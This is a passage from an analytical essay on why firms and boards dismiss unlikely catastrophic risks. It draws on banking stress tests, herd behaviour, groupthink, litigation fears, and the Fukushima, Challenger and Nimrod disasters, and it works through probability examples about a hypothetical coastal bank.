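At least one banker described this motive openly before the global financial crisis. Andrew Haldane (2009) recalled the exchange in *Why banks failed the stress test*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability. A few years earlier, the Bank and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, had begun holding seminars with banks. At the first, officials asked the banks which stresses they routinely tested. The answers suggested very mild ones, so the officials asked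 why, wondering whether the cause was disaster myopia or the difficulty of tracing how one bank's troubles spread to others.

One of the bankers gave a simpler explanation. Individuals and teams had no incentive to run severe stress tests and show them to management, because if such a severe shock came, they would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs. The authorities would also have to step in to save the bank and others like it.

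The banker's first reason was that staff could lose their jobs in a disaster, which gives them less reason to study one than it might seem. A team that ran the test could not prevent a recession or a market panic. It could only persuade the bank to take less risk, which would certainly reduce this year's bonuses. And once a shock is bad enough for people to lose their jobs, a worse one does them little more harm. The manager in the example loses €1 million whether her firm loses €100 million or €500 million, so she gains nothing personally from a test that distinguishes between the two.

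This remark comes from one unnamed banker, and Haldane retold it years later. It is still more useful than most explanations of the crisis, because the banker made it before there was a disaster to excuse. Haldane thought the banker had been proved right about both the bonuses and the rescue. However, he did not conclude that bankers had judged the odds correctly, and he listed disaster myopia among the causes of the failure in the same speech.

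Haldane also described a later exercise, in which the Bank and the regulator asked banks to run some common scenarios through their models. Some banks replied that they ran such tests only once a year, for regulatory purposes, and that a new one would take months. He concluded that they were using stress tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks, and called the practice "regulatory camouflage".

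### The person who warns

Guttentag and Herring argue that the staff who limit a bank's exposure lose influence when they are most needed. While lending is expanding and profitable, loan officers can point to their contribution in each year's accounts, and they gain more say over the bank's policy. The other staff's contribution is harder to see. Haldane describes the same contest as an arm-wrestle between risk-takers and risk managers, which becomes one-sided when returns are high and risks appear low. Banks were also competing for higher returns, which gave each bank's risk-takers another argument.

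Risk managers struggle to get credit because people can see a false alarm but not a prevented disaster. Suppose a risk officer persuades the firm in the example to close the activity. Over the next three years the firm gives up €36 million, which everyone can see in the accounts. There is an 88.5 percent chance that no shock comes in that time, and the officer then appears to have wasted the money. If a shock does come, the firm escapes it, and colleagues may never learn how much the firm would have lost. The officer is most likely to get credit if the shock ruins a competitor that continued the activity.

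Three years without a shock should do little harm to the officer's reputation, because this is nearly as likely if the yearly chance of a shock is 4 percent as if it is 0.4 percent. But colleagues who took "4 percent a year" to mean that disaster was coming will remember a failed prediction.

An officer whom the firm overrules is hardly better off. Usually the shock doesn't come, and the people who ignored the warning collect their bonuses. If it does come, the officer was right but may still lose their job along with everyone else.

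### Being wrong alone

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), explain why a manager who cares about her reputation may copy others even when her own information suggests she shouldn't. In their model, some managers are able and some are not, and nobody knows which, not even the managers. Able managers tend to receive the same useful information, because they observe the same reality, and so they tend to make the same mistakes. The others receive noise that differs from one manager to the next. An employer who sees two managers disagree can therefore infer that at least one of them probably lacks ability.

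Suppose, for example, that half of all managers are able. Able managers all reach the same view of whether an activity is dangerous, and that view is correct 80 percent of the time. The rest guess independently and are right half the time. After two managers give their opinions and the truth comes out, their employer uses Bayes' rule to update the chance that the second manager is able from its starting value of 50 percent.

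| Second manager's opinion | First manager was also right or wrong | First manager took the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

If both managers are wrong, the second manager's reputation falls by 4 points, because able managers are sometimes wrong together. It falls by 37 points if only the second manager is wrong. It rises by just 3 points if only the second manager is right, because disagreement counts against both managers.

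Now suppose that danger and safety are equally likely at the start. The first manager has called the activity safe, and the second privately thinks it dangerous. Their views cancel out, so each is as likely as the other to be right. If the second manager speaks up, her reputation will on average fall to 33 percent. If she agrees, and the employer takes her agreement for an honest opinion, it will on average rise to 56 percent. She agrees, and the firm never learns that the two managers' information conflicted. (An employer who understands what she is doing will learn nothing from her agreement and leave her reputation at 50 percent, which is still better than 33.)

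This motive can lead a manager to follow the herd even when she has no hope of a government rescue. The argument depends on able people making the same mistakes. If able managers were never wrong, any error would expose a manager as a poor one, even if others had made it too. The argument fits rare shocks well, because almost everyone misses them, and a manager who misses one can say that the best people in the industry did too.

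### How managers treat small chances

Managers may also dismiss an unlikely danger because they do not think in terms of probabilities. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira drew this conclusion from interviews and surveys of executives. Many paid little attention to probability estimates and thought of risk mainly as how bad an outcome could be. They also tended to ignore very unlikely outcomes, however serious, which resembles the threshold heuristic.

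The executives also believed they could change the odds. They distinguished gamblers, who accept the odds, from good managers, who take on a danger and then bring it under control. A manager with this outlook can sincerely dismiss a 4 percent estimate because she thinks it describes what would happen to somebody less capable.

March and Shapira add that people usually decide after the event whether a manager took a sensible risk or gambled. If a hundred managers each independently ran an activity like the one in the example, about eighty-eight would finish their three years without a shock. Their firms would have good results to reward and little reason to ask how the managers had treated the danger. The firms would then promote people who had learned from experience that such dangers can be managed. The evidence comes largely from what executives said about themselves, so it is a better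 guide to how they like to think about risk than to how they act when facing a particular decision.

### When everyone else denies it

In the explanations so far, the manager either knows the odds and ignores them or pays them little attention. The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) offers a third explanation, in which a group comes to believe something false because the truth is painful. In his model, people's expectations affect how they feel today, so bad news hurts before anything bad has happened. They can face the news, which lets them act on it, or explain it away and feel better for a while.

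Whether an employee gains by dismissing bad news depends on what her colleagues do. Suppose she learns that her firm's main project is in danger. Facing this would let her take precautions, such as looking for another job, which are worth €15,000 to her. It would also fill her with dread, which is as bad for her as losing half the amount she still expects to lose. If her colleagues face the news and scale the project back, she still expects to lose €20,000. The dread is then equivalent to losing €10,000, so she is €5,000 better off facing the truth. If her colleagues carry on regardless, she expects to lose €60,000. The dread is then equivalent to losing €30,000, so she is €15,000 better off in denial.

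Bénabou finds that denial spreads when one person's denial harms the others, because it gives them more to dread. When it helps them, as when an optimist works harder on a shared project, they have less to dread and find it easier to be realistic. The same firm could settle into general realism or general denial, depending on what its members expect of one another. Bénabou also finds that denial spreads down a hierarchy, because employees' futures depend heavily on what their leaders do, while a leader's depends much less on any one employee.

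The model also explains why a group might treat dissenters badly. Before any bad news arrives, members may want to protect people who speak up, because they might one day need the warning. Once they have received bad news and dismissed it, anyone who repeats it takes away their comfort, which gives them a reason to silence her.

In Bénabou's mathematical model, people sincerely believe that the danger is small because believing it makes them feel better, so misjudgement and self-interest are hard to separate. Sending them another report might achieve very little. The model shows that such denial could sustain itself among otherwise sensible people, but other evidence is needed to show that it happened in a particular firm.

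### The danger of writing it down

Yearly pay sets managers' interests against their firm's, but the firm itself may also have a legal reason to avoid recording a danger. If someone is hurt, the strongest evidence against the firm can be a document showing that it knew of the danger, calculated the cost of removing it and decided not to pay.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi has argued that American juries punish companies for doing such analyses at all. His *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) cites the case of a six-year-old boy who died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which are added to any compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages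 against General Motors (GM) after a fuel fire severely burned the occupants of a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs had used a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer calculated that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car.

The jury in the GM case may have been punishing a bad decision that the memo happened to reveal, rather than the analysis itself, because the analysis was bad. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, notes that the memo valued a life at $200,000, when economists' estimates at the time of the trial were about $7 million. He calculates that moving the fuel tank would have brought $77 of benefit per car, and the plaintiffs put the cost of moving it at $8.59 per car.

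In an experiment published in 2000, Viscusi tried to separate the two. He gave 489 people who were eligible for jury service a description of a car company that had decided against a safer electrical design. Different groups read different versions. In the main versions, the safer design would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $400 a vehicle and $4 million for each life saved. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. After reading standard legal instructions, the participants said whether they would award punitive damages and how much.

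When the company had done no analysis, 85 percent of participants favored punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When its analysis valued each life at $800,000, the share stayed about the same, but the median award rose to $3.5 million. In a third version, the company valued each life at $3 million, the figure the government's road safety regulator used at the time. Participants were no less likely to punish the company, and the median award rose to $10 million. Viscusi suggests that they took the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message.

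Participants read that the company with no analysis "thought there might be some risk" but did not believe it would be significant. So a company that had noticed a danger and dismissed it did better than one that had counted the expected deaths. A firm's lawyers could reasonably conclude that dismissing a risk vaguely is safer than estimating it carefully.

In a follow-up with 206 people, most of the penalty disappeared when the company explained what it had done instead. When a staff engineer had done the analysis and the company had ignored it, 89 percent favored punitive damages, with a median award of $3 million. In another version, the company explained that similar analyses had led it to choose other safety improvements that might save more lives for less money. The share fell to 76 percent and the median award to $1 million, the same as for no analysis. This suggests that the greatest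 legal danger lies in studying hazards and making no safety improvements as a result.

Psychologists and lawyers have disputed what these results mean. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (2000), MacCoun accepts the finding for the sake of argument but doubts Viscusi's view that it reflects hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an accident, how predictable it was. All participants knew the accident had happened, and Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that they may simply have rejected trading lives against money. If so, teaching jurors about probability would not change their verdicts.

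A broader objection is that surveys don't reproduce the conditions of a jury trial. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes the research program that included Viscusi's study. Exxon paid for much of this research while appealing a $5.3 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Vidmar shows that participants in some of the other experiments read only a few sentences about each case, most of them favorable to the plaintiff, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and arguments from both sides. Real awards of punitive damages are also rare. Florida's state courts averaged about twenty-three a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7 percent of these concerned defective products.

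Companies may therefore fear such awards more than their frequency justifies. A $4.8 billion verdict is easy to remember, so the availability heuristic would lead executives to overestimate the chance of another. The same heuristic leads firms to underestimate the risk of disasters they no longer remember well.

Later experiments only partly support the idea that jurors ignore costs and benefits. Jaeger (2021) found in four experiments that people's judgments of whether someone had behaved reasonably never depended on whether the precautions were worth their cost, but consistently depended on how other people behaved. This gives a firm a legal reason to do what its competitors do. However, *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger 2025) reports five further experiments, with 1,046 participants, in which people judged a defendant more harshly when the precaution would have cost less than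 the harm it was expected to prevent. They also gave extra weight to the probability of harm, even when they knew exactly what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. Neither set of experiments settles whether people punish a company for doing the analysis, but the second suggests that a record showing harm was likely could hurt a company even if the precaution was not worth the money.

Some firms have tried to control what their staff write. Viscusi describes a confidential memo in which GM told employees to avoid "judgment words" such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "catastrophic" in reports and presentations. People at GM also had ways of avoiding responsibility in meetings. In the "GM nod", everyone agreed that something should be done, with no intention of doing it. In the "GM salute", people folded their arms and pointed at one another.

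Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits probably helped to create this culture, although he acknowledges that nobody has established this. Silence also had costs. GM had learned that a faulty ignition switch could cut a car's power and stop its airbags from inflating, and in 2007 it estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. Its officials had classified the fault as a matter of customer convenience, and GM did not report it to the regulator until 2014. The government then fined GM $35 million, the most the law allowed and about a third of the estimated cost of the recall. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted fifty claims for deaths.

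## How does a failure path come to be called implausible?

The Basel Committee found in May 2009 that bank boards had often called extreme scenarios implausible, but a scenario can lose support long before it reaches a board. It passes through several layers of management, and each may weaken it even if no manager stands to gain by dismissing it.

An analyst at the hypothetical coastal bank spends six weeks on the oil spill scenario, studying tanker routes and talking to hotel owners, and writes a thirty-page report. The head of hotel lending, who had no part in the work, replies that his borrowers have survived bad summers before. A risk committee cuts the report to a paragraph and rates the spill "remote". The board sees one line in a table of forty and moves on. The scenario has been dismissed without anyone lying or showing that the analyst was wrong.

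Real banks had similar weaknesses. At some, the risk department ran stress tests with little involvement from the business departments, which often did not find the results credible. Many banks had separate units testing separate kinds of risk, so nobody saw how the risks might combine. In some cases, retail lenders were reducing their exposure to American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) while traders were still optimistic about securities backed by the same mortgages. The Committee thought a firm-wide test should have compared the lenders' knowledge with the traders' optimism.

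Most senior managers also saw little value in reverse stress tests because they thought the event in question was very unlikely, though nobody had yet examined its probability.

### What counts as plausible?

The usual standard for a stress test scenario, "severe but plausible", sensibly excludes events such as a meteorite strike, which would ruin any bank and teach its board nothing. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) warn in *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* that very implausible scenarios can create a false sense of alarm, while a test that omits dangerous ones can create an illusion of safety.

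But the phrase doesn't specify a probability. One director may call a scenario plausible if it has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, and another only if he has seen something like it. Severe scenarios also tend to be rarer than mild ones, so a board can object to almost any informative scenario as implausible without saying how likely it would have to be to count as plausible.

Many people judge whether a failure is plausible by looking for a precedent. Before the crisis, banks frequently based their scenarios on a past market event. These scenarios could not capture the risks of new products, and the crisis lasted longer than the events they were based on. Robert Kates described a similar mistake in a 1962 study of flood plains, quoted in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). He found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers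 thought they should worry about. Looking for a precedent makes sense for a river with three centuries of records, but a new product has too short a history for the lack of a precedent to reveal much.

A board can also accept that a disaster might happen but assume that managers would act in time. The Committee found that most banks, in their stress tests, did not challenge assumptions about how quickly and cheaply they could raise capital, or hedge or sell their positions.

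One such assumption can change the result from failure to survival. The spill would cost the coastal bank a fifth of its €400 million in hotel loans, or €80 million, which is its entire net worth. Suppose the bank plans to sell half of these loans as soon as oil appears, at a discount of 5 percent. It would lose €10 million on the sale and €40 million on the loans it kept, and would survive with €30 million. But a buyer who knows about the spill might demand a discount of 30 percent. The bank would then lose €60 million on the sale and €100 million in total, more than if it had sold nothing. If the report assumes the 5 percent discount, the board can call the spill survivable and never discuss how likely it is.

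### Forty chances of one in a thousand

Suppose the forty lines in the coastal bank's table are forty different paths to ruin, each with a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any year. Each one looks negligible, since even over thirty years it has only about a 3 percent chance of happening.

If the paths are independent, the bank's chance of avoiding all forty in a year is 0.999 to the fortieth power, or 96.1 percent, which leaves a 3.9 percent chance of ruin. Over thirty years, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,200 (forty paths times thirty years), or about 30 percent, which leaves a 70 percent chance of ruin. A board that considers one path at a time can dismiss all forty without making an obvious mistake.

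The paths may not be independent, however, because several may begin with the same event. A deep recession could empty the hotels, frighten depositors and bankrupt the bank's insurer. The table shows how the result would change if such an event set off all forty paths at once. Each path still has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year in every row.

| Source of each path's risk | Chance of ruin in a year | Chance of ruin in thirty years |
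|---|---|---|
| Forty separate causes | 3.9% | 70% |
| Half from a shared trigger, half from separate causes | 2.0% | 46% |
| A single shared trigger | 0.1% | 3% |

Ruin is less likely when the paths overlap, because the bad events happen in the same years instead of different ones. If the board doesn't know how the paths overlap, it can say only that the yearly chance of ruin is between 0.1 and 4 percent.

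Disaster is more likely when a firm's safeguards can fail from the same cause. Suppose a path leads to disaster only if three safeguards fail in the same year, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing that year. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose a fire would disable all three, and that each safeguard's 10 percent chance of failing includes a 1 percent chance of such a fire. The chance of disaster rises to about 1.1 percent, although each safeguard is as reliable as before.

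Slovic and colleagues include the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama among their examples of how experts overlook paths to disaster. Because the electrical cables controlling the plant's safety systems were not separated, one fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. An analyst who multiplied the five systems' small failure probabilities would have reached a tiny but almost meaningless number, because that calculation assumes the systems fail independently.

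Detail can also make a scenario easier to dismiss. The analyst at the coastal bank describes a particular spill so that the board can follow the chain of events, but each detail she adds makes that exact story less likely. The bank would fail if many hotels lost two summers' business, which an epidemic or a terrorist attack could also cause. If the board puts the probability of the spill at 0.1 percent, it still hasn't considered how likely the hotels are to default together.

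The major official stress tests in the United States and the European Union each use a single adverse scenario, but Aikman and colleagues propose examining many at once. They use a model of the euro area's economies and about ninety of its banks to simulate a large number of possible futures, which gives a probability distribution for each bank's solvency. They then work back from the worst outcomes to the scenarios that produced them. This removes the temptation to reject scenarios one by one. But the model takes its shocks from estimates based on past data, so it can combine familiar problems in new ways more easily than it can produce unprecedented ones.

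### Causes that nobody wrote down

The table of forty paths covers only what the bank's staff thought of. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on how well people allow for causes that an analysis leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, for a car that would not start.

One group of college students saw a tree of reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every hundred starting failures each branch would cause. Two more groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have included the missing causes' share, but they included only a small part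 of it. The experimenters also tested professional mechanics with an average of about fifteen years' experience.

| Group | Number of people | Share given to "all other problems" | Share consistent with the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
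| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This result is more worrying for a board, because it means an incomplete list of causes can make the failure itself seem less likely.

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which seems harsh. With the same branches missing, the students made about 16 percent of the necessary adjustment and the mechanics about 41 percent. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

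The students also had some reason to trust the diagram, because people who draw fault trees normally include the main causes. A board makes the same assumption about its risk department. Whether the assumption is safe depends on how hard the department looked for possible failures, and the board can't tell that from the finished list.

Even a scenario on the list may fail to convince a reader who can't picture it. Studies have found that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. People who imagined being arrested, for example, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) reports a later experiment on what happens when the event is hard to imagine.

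In one experiment, students read about an invented disease. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined the disease with the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine it with the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to. The latter apparently took the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that it was improbable.

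If the same thing happens in boardrooms, asking directors to imagine a novel scenario could make them more skeptical of it. An analyst who has spent six weeks picturing a spill may overestimate its likelihood because it has become easy to imagine. The effect may be weaker on a board, since the students were judging their own health and directors can ask questions and demand figures.

### The tsunami calculation at Fukushima

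In 2008, engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) calculated that a tsunami could reach about 15.7 meters at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Four of the plant's reactors stood on ground only 10 meters above sea level.

In 2002, a Japanese government body that assesses earthquake risk concluded that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, a deep fault zone off the country's northeastern coast. It put the chance within thirty years at about 20 percent for the whole zone and about 6 percent for any particular stretch. No such earthquake was on record off Fukushima, so Tepco's engineers applied the assessment there by taking a model of an 1896 earthquake from farther north, moving it to the sea off Fukushima, and calculating how high the water would rise.

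Staff presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, in June 2008. At the end of July, he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method first. Tepco did not build defenses against the higher wave in the meantime. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake much larger than the one in the calculation sent a tsunami over the site. The water flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors at once, and three reactors melted down.

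Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the 2002 assessment was credible enough to act on. In September 2019, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former Tepco executives, including Muto, of criminal negligence. It held that the assessment was not reliable enough to require them to shut the plant down. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court made them final for the two surviving defendants in March 2025.

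In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court reached the opposite conclusion in a civil case brought by shareholders. It held that the assessment was reliable enough to oblige the executives to act, and that making important buildings and rooms watertight could have prevented the disaster. It ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

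The Supreme Court had also ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable. It reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. That reasoning leaves open whether the warning was credible.

The two district court decisions differ partly because they considered different precautions. Shutting down a nuclear plant is extremely expensive, so justifying it takes strong evidence. Watertight doors cost far less and could be worth having even if the wave is unlikely. A board that considers only the most expensive response will find it much easier to call a scenario implausible.

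An acquittal is also weak evidence that a company was right to wait. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) draws on Heather Douglas's comparison of courts with emergency rooms. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, while emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. A company deciding whether to protect a nuclear plant is more like an emergency room. This difference doesn't explain the 2025 civil ruling, however, which also went in the executives' favor.

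The delay was less risky than the outcome suggests. If the chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima was 6 percent over thirty years, it was about half a percent over the thirty-one months between Muto's decision and the disaster. Tepco was therefore unlucky even if the scenario was credible. But it could have taken cheap precautions while it waited for the study.

### When a lucky escape looks like proof

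Fukushima Daiichi had no close precedent for the wave its engineers calculated. A firm may also come close to disaster several times and grow more confident each time, because it treats each near miss as a success.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, although only chance had prevented a failure. Ratings of both differed significantly from ratings of the manager whose mission failed.

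In the next experiments, participants decided how to operate a rover on Mars. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same information about the chance of failure, and gave one group an extra paragraph about past near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A firm's official estimate could therefore stay the same while its managers became more willing to take the risk.

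Whether a near miss should reassure anyone depends on what was uncertain beforehand. Suppose the coastal bank estimates that a tanker runs aground nearby once in fifty years, and is about as confident as if it had watched for fifty years and seen one grounding. It also thinks half of all groundings cause a ruinous spill, but has no real evidence for that figure. Together, these estimates imply a 1 percent yearly chance of a ruinous spill. The next year, a tanker runs aground and floats free without leaking.

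When a tanker runs aground without spilling, Bayes' rule raises the estimated chance of a grounding from 1 in 50 to 2 in 51. If every possible spill rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimated chance that a grounding causes a spill falls from a half to a third. Multiplying the two shows that the overall chance of a spill rises from 1 percent to 1.3 percent, so the near miss should make the bank slightly more worried. If the bank had already known exactly how often tankers run aground, its estimate would have fallen to about 0.7 percent. People who feel reassured have taken into account that the ship didn't leak but ignored that it ran aground.

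How people describe a near miss matters too. In later work, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimated future dangers and took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes this work.

### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

NASA had experienced near misses for years before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* on January 28, 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed it. All seven people aboard died.

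Price writes that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster supplier Thiokol, had warned managers about the seals six months before the launch. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues concluded that it would be too cold to fly safely. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

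The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

Before the accident, the shuttle had flown twenty-four times without a loss, which was too few flights to settle the disagreement. The chance of such a record is about 79 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and almost 100 percent if it is 1 in 100,000, the management's. The loss on the twenty-fifth flight was much stronger evidence, and it supported the engineers. The chance of at least one loss in twenty-five flights is about 22 percent on their figure and 0.025 percent on the management's, a ratio of nearly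 900 to 1. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Price describes the 1 in 100,000 figure as the level of risk that NASA's management aimed for. It is reasonable to have a target, but a target is not evidence that the machine meets it. If managers use the target as their estimate of the actual risk, a warning of danger will seem to contradict an established fact.

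Feynman also criticized how NASA interpreted damage to the seals on earlier flights. In some cases, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, and officials took this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so the damage meant something was wrong and nobody understood it. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

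The same kind of reassurance recurred with another part of the shuttle, its insulating foam. According to ScienceBlog, pieces of foam had struck the craft on at least seven launches before a strike led to the loss of *Columbia* and its crew in 2003.

### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All fourteen people aboard died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod about two years earlier, under a project run by the Ministry of Defence.

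The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the loss. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the danger but had failed to identify it. People involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE had not finished assessing the hazards, leaving more than 40 percent "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified", but it gave the ministry the impression that the job was complete.

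The Nimrod safety case treated a fuel leak in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable. The air force's own board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about forty fuel leaks a year. The maintenance records already contained the evidence needed to correct the safety case's estimate.

In November 2004, a hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely. Haddon-Cave thought this serious near miss should have been a wake-up call. Thirty years of flying was good evidence that a Nimrod would probably survive its next flight, but much weaker evidence about a fire that might destroy one aircraft in many thousands of flights, especially as the fleet grew older and refueled in the air more often.

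### When is dismissal reasonable?

Most disasters that people imagine never happen. If the coastal bank dismissed all forty of its scenarios, it would expect to be right about thirty-nine of them over the next thirty years. Fukushima, *Challenger* and the Nimrod are well known because the danger was real, while scenarios that companies sensibly ignored don't get public inquiries. Hindsight also makes the warnings before those disasters look clearer than they were.

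Discussing a remote danger can also make it seem more likely than the evidence supports. Slovic and colleagues give the example of recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms. Leading researchers said publicly that new organisms might escape from laboratories, and quickly regretted it. The most frightening scenarios received the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

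A firm can't afford to guard against everything. If a special defense against oil spills cost €500,000 a year, the bank would be right to do without it, because the expected loss at a 0.1 percent chance is only €80,000 a year. Separate defenses against all forty scenarios would cost €20 million a year, which might itself ruin the bank.

But although it is sensible for the bank to reject each of the forty separate defenses, it is a mistake to treat the combined risk as zero. If the paths are independent, their combined expected loss is about €3.1 million a year. It could be worth spending up to that amount each year on something that helps in every case, such as holding more capital. The true value of that protection could be higher, since failure also harms people outside the bank.

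Worse scenarios also take more evidence to dismiss. Price's rule is that a more disastrous failure has to be more improbable before anyone can safely ignore it, and he argues that the burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want to set a catastrophe aside. A hotel might reasonably ignore a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a week's bookings. The chance of a meltdown would have to be much smaller before the operator of a nuclear plant could ignore it.

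A careful board also allows for the possibility that its analysis is wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of a spill at 0.1 percent a year, but accepts a 5 percent chance that the analysis is badly mistaken and the true figure is 5 percent. Its overall estimate should be 0.95 × 0.1 percent plus 0.05 × 5 percent, or about 0.35 percent. Most of the estimated risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so further refining the original 0.1 percent would achieve little.

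Such mistakes are common even when people feel certain. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people said which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right only 81 percent of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. These tests were small or artificial, but they are good reason to doubt a board that claims to know a risk is below 1 in 1,000.

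A board's reason for dismissing a scenario is often more revealing than the number it assigns. Suppose the coastal bank dismisses the spill because the authorities have moved the shipping lane 100 kilometers offshore, where currents would carry any oil out to sea. An oceanographer could check this reason, and it would not justify dismissing a bank run or an epidemic. The board also knows what should change its mind, such as a decision to move the lane back.

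Suppose the board says that the bank has survived for forty years and its managers would act in time. It could give the same reasons for dismissing every line in the table, so those reasons contain almost no information about oil spills. The assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had the same defect, since people could cite its thirty years of flying to dismiss any hazard on the aircraft.

Asking for more research can be reasonable too, provided somebody decides how to manage the danger until the results arrive. The coastal bank could commission a study of tanker traffic and stop increasing its hotel lending in the meantime. If it commissions the study but keeps increasing its lending, it is treating the spill as implausible until the study is finished.

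## Do firms misjudge the danger, or know it and take it anyway?

Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a shock. Proof would require knowing both how likely the shock was and how likely the bank's managers thought it was, and usually nobody knows either.

Hindsight makes this question harder to answer, because after a disaster the danger looks obvious and the managers who missed it look either blind or dishonest. Guttentag and Herring expected readers to object that their account of the debt crisis relied on hindsight, so they applied the same reasoning to a danger that had not yet caused a crisis, banks' dependence on short-term borrowing that lenders could refuse to renew. This warning did not rely on hindsight, but it gave no date, which makes its accuracy hard to judge. Lenders did stop lending to Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two large American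 investment banks, but only in 2008, twenty-two years after the warning.

How people handle their own money can still favor one explanation over the other, because it reveals something about their beliefs. Someone who thinks a danger is negligible will stay exposed to it, while someone who knows it is serious will look for protection.

### What can a person's own money reveal?

Suppose the head of hotel lending at the hypothetical coastal bank owns a €500,000 seafront apartment that would lose 30 percent of its value in a ruinous oil spill. If he tells the board that a spill is implausible while quietly selling the apartment, he probably doesn't believe what he is telling them. He is more likely to be sincere if he keeps it.

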